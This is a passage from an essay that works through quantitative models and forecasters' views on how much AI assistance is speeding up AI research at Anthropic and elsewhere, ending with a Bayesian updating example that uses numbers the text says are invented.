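times as fast. Take *p* and *w* as one half, and suppose a forecaster reads Anthropic's eightfold rise in code as eightfold labour. Software progress speeds up by √8, or 2.83, and overall progress by (2.83 + 1)/2, or about 1.9. If the true labour uplift is 2, software speeds up by 1.41 and overall progress by about 1.2. The first forecaster expects 23 months' worth of ordinary progress in the next year, and the second expects 14 or 15.

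The 1.9 happens to equal METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, but this does not show that code output can be treated as labour. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October with its past pace and included every cause of the change, whereas the code figure is from the second quarter and the formula covers only the effect of AI.

The formula gives the speed-up at the moment the uplift arrives. If uplift then stays at 8, the speed-up shrinks as ideas get harder to find. With *r* at 1 and software efficiency that used to double once a year, the overall speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.2 within a year.

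The weights matter as much as the uplift. The last column below works backwards, to the labour uplift that would double overall progress.

| Software's share (*p*) | Labour's weight (*w*) | Speed-up if uplift is 2 | Speed-up if uplift is 8 | Uplift that doubles progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.3 | 1.12 | 1.43 | 39 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.91 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 0.7 | 1.31 | 2.64 | 4.8 |
| 2/3 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.58 | 21 |
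| 2/3 | 0.55 | 1.31 | 2.43 | 5.3 |
| 2/3 | 0.7 | 1.42 | 3.19 | 3.7 |

Redwood Research prefers the weights in the fifth row but finds any labour weight from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company that spends its money well will divide it between labour and compute in proportion to their weights. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which points to the lower end of the range, although companies may not spend their money well.

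People who make decisions about AI already disagree about the weights. In April, Anthropic wrote that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If that means ten times the fourfold uplift in its poll, the required uplift is about 40-fold, which matches the first row. Redwood Research was very sceptical and put the figure at about 5-fold. A company that expects to need a 40-fold uplift will think it is much further from its own danger threshold than one that expects to need 5-fold.

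### From the pace of progress to labour uplift

Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled and asks how much AI must be helping. If software was half of progress and training compute has kept growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Cotra uses a software speed-up of two to three times, because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, the labour uplift must be the square of the software speed-up, or between 4 and 9.

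That was the requirement when the speed-up began. Ideas have since become harder to find, and hiring has not sped up to match, so Cotra guesses the required uplift is now about 10, but says it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

In the growth model, the labour requirement can rise quickly. Suppose *r* is 1 and software efficiency used to double once a year. Six months at twice that pace produce half a doubling more than usual, which multiplies the necessary effort by √2 and the necessary labour by 2, from 4 to 8. Six months at three times the old pace produce one extra doubling, which multiplies the necessary labour by 4, from 9 to 36.

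An uplift of 36 is hard to believe when Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Either software progress has sped up closer to twofold than threefold, or labour has a weight above one half. With a labour weight of 0.7, tripling the pace of software progress would require an uplift of 4.8 at first and about 13 after six months, which is much closer to the staff's figure. Their reports aren't conclusive, though, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

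### How counts distort a forecast

Treating a rise in output as an equal rise in labour overstates the speed-up, and the error grows as output rises. Kwa's central estimate is that an eightfold rise in code output reflects a labour uplift of about 2.5 times, which gives an overall speed-up of 1.3 times. Treating it as an eightfold rise in labour would give 1.9. If Anthropic's code output reached 30 times its old level, the same mistake would give 3.2.

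A forecaster can also mistake a single jump for a new growth rate. The title of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pace four times the normal one. A year at that pace would bring four years of progress. But the essay suggests that the jump may be temporary, because Anthropic may have used an unusual amount of compute. If progress then returned to its old pace, the year would bring 18 months of progress, 8 in the first two months and 10 in the remaining ten.

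Adoption can grow quickly, but its share can't exceed 100%. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share is now at least 5%, it can grow at most another 20-fold. The same limit applies to productivity gains that come from more people using a tool. If a tool triples the output of anyone who uses it, and the proportion of staff using it rises from 10% to 90% in a year, average output rises from 1.2 to 2.8 times the unaided level. That looks like the start of an explosion, but output can rise by at most another 7% the next year unless the tool itself improves.

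Several indicators that rise together may provide only one piece of evidence. If a company gives all its researchers a better coding agent, merged code, agent use and staff estimates of productivity will all go up. Suppose each rise is twice as likely if research has sped up as if it hasn't. A forecaster who treats the three rises as independent would multiply the odds of a speed-up by eight, but if all three only reflect use of the new agent, the odds should just double.

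It is also a mistake to conclude that nothing has changed because a count is inflated. An eightfold increase in code can greatly overstate the increase in research and still reflect a labour uplift of 2.5. Flat public records are also weak evidence that nothing has changed when companies keep their best methods private. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than before, in significant part because it assumed smaller speed-ups before full automation. Within a year, METR's assessment had made that assumption look too cautious.

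### What different forecasters conclude

Cotra's compounding argument depends on AI continuing to get better at the work of improving AI. If progress is now twice as fast as it used to be and stays at that pace, the next year brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles every six months, the next year brings 4.3 years' worth, and if it doubles every three months, 10.8. Even doubling every six months would bring more progress in one year than there was between the first version of ChatGPT and the models of early 2026.

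METR's findings give the argument some support. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But this finding is also compatible with a loop that strengthens for a while and then levels off below 1.

Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI for the AI Futures Project, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. In August, the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their strongest argument is that even a straight-line extrapolation of the recent pace, with no compounding, reaches this point by about the end of 2027. Other methods, such as extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is led by AI, give dates from late 2027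 to mid-2028.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from Anthropic's measurements or its staff's reports. The straight-line method also requires an assumption about how many index points separate today's models from the best human researchers at judging what to work on. Models are still weak on tests of that skill. Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote quickly and that errors are possible.

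In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his forecast. He had expected superintelligence to take the better part of a decade and now expects it by 2030, partly because of METR's report. His change of view is therefore not separate evidence for what METR found.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects extremely rapid progress. But he uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to calculate that this loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Modest assumptions give a result in that range. If the labour uplift rose to 2 over the same 16 index points and labour has a weight of one half, the loop's strength is 0.14, about a seventh of the strength required. Naam also argues that companies already need exponentially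 more resources to keep up the present pace, so better AI may only prevent a slowdown.

Naam wrote in September, before METR's assessment, which weakens his claim that there were no signs of runaway acceleration more than it weakens his model. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak for runaway acceleration, as he estimated, its strength is 0.1 to 0.2, and in the long run it would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's numbers imply that AI is already making Anthropic's progress 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast. If the loop can maintain that pace, its strength is about 0.4, two to four times Naam's estimate. A sudden rise in uplift can temporarily push the pace above its long-run level, so 0.4 may be too high. Either way, METR's finding doesn't show that the loop's strength has reached 1, and Naam may still be right that it hasn't.

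Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This forecast was reasonable, because with Redwood's weights, its April guess of a labour uplift of 1.55 gives a speed-up of 1.18, and even an uplift of 2 gives only 1.3. Greenblatt had already written that spring, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that he had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be a decent amount faster.

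If METR's numbers are right, the same weights imply a labour uplift of between 3.2 and 3.7 in October. Either the uplift more than doubled in about six months, the April guess was too low, or METR credits AI with too much of the speed-up. If the speed-up grew during the year, a forecast for the whole year should also be lower than a measurement in October, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

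Some researchers expect a shortage of computing power to hold back any intelligence explosion. Suppose AI does all the research and labour has a weight of one half in research effort. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but research effort rises only by a factor of √2 if compute for experiments stays fixed. The loop sustains itself only if *r* is above 2, and Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4. Companies also behave as if experiments were valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training.

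Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If experiments need half the compute each time software efficiency doubles, research effort doubles too, and an *r* above 1 is enough again. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, since some methods help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is training compute to match them, so progress eventually stops without more chips. They add that researchers may have found so many methods that depend on scale because their companies kept buying more chips, and that they might look for different methods if the supply of new chips ran out.

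METR's findings limit how much compute can be constraining research now. Suppose labour and compute are such poor substitutes that unlimited labour could at most double research effort (a CES function with σ = 0.5 and equal weights). If software accounts for half of progress, AI could then make overall progress at most 1.5 times as fast, less than the 1.6 to 1.7 times that METR's numbers imply. But even if more labour is useful today, there could still be too few experiments for it to work on after another tenfold increase.

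The supply of compute is also still growing. Kwa notes that it triples every year, which by itself raises research effort about 1.6-fold a year if compute has a weight of 0.45. The case that compute will limit research is strongest if that growth slows. Power, money and local opposition could all slow it, and Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

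### Updating a forecast step by step

A forecaster can combine evidence of such different quality with Bayes' rule. They start with a probability for each hypothesis, multiply it by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The example below uses invented numbers for the three hypotheses: AI only increases output, AI raises the pace of progress once, or the speed-up compounds.

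| Evidence | Likelihood if output only | Likelihood if one-off | Likelihood if compounding | Probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 50%, 35%, 15% |
| Papers double | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 49%, 34%, 17% |
| A record series breaks | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 35%, 41%, 24% |
| The capability slope doubles | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 17%, 49%, 34% |

The doubling of papers barely changes the probabilities of the three hypotheses, because easier writing makes it likely under all of them. The break in a record series is stronger evidence, but it could also come from more attempts or from a discovery that doesn't improve AI training. The doubled slope is the strongest evidence, provided that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. A doubled slope still has a likelihood of 0.2 if AI only increases output, because the slope of Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in 2024, when AI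 did little of the research.

If the forecaster had mistaken papers for progress and given a doubling of papers the same likelihoods as a doubled slope, that doubling would have cut the probability of the output-only hypothesis from 50% to 27% before any evidence about the models came in.

The likelihoods in each row should also take the earlier rows into account. If a new training method both broke the record and steepened the slope, the steeper slope is less surprising once the record has been broken. If we therefore raise the last likelihood for the output-only hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.5, the hypothesis ends up with a probability of 34% instead of 17%.

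The starting probabilities matter too. A sceptic who starts at 60%, 35% and 5% ends at 25%, 61% and 14%. The sceptic and the first forecaster now both think a one-off speed-up is most likely, and both have more than doubled their probability of compounding, but they still disagree about how likely compounding is.

They could settle much of this by waiting for another measurement. Suppose a second steepening within the next year has a likelihood of 0.05 if AI only increases output, 0.15 if the speed-up was one-off and 0.6 if it compounds. The first forecaster's probability of compounding would then rise from 34% to 71% if the slope steepens again, and fall to 19% if it doesn't.

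A forecaster can turn the probabilities into dates for a milestone that is three years away at the old pace. Reaching it takes three years if AI only increases output and the old pace returns, 18 months if the pace stays doubled, and just under 10 months if the pace starts at twice the old one and doubles every six months. The final probabilities in the table give a 34% chance of reaching the milestone within a year and an 83% chance within 18 months, up from 15% and 50% with the starting probabilities.

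The 34% estimate depends heavily on how fast the speed-up compounds. If the pace doubled only every two years, the milestone would take more than 14 months even under the compounding hypothesis, and the chance of reaching it within a year would drop to zero. A careful forecaster would therefore average the estimate over a range of doubling times instead of choosing one.
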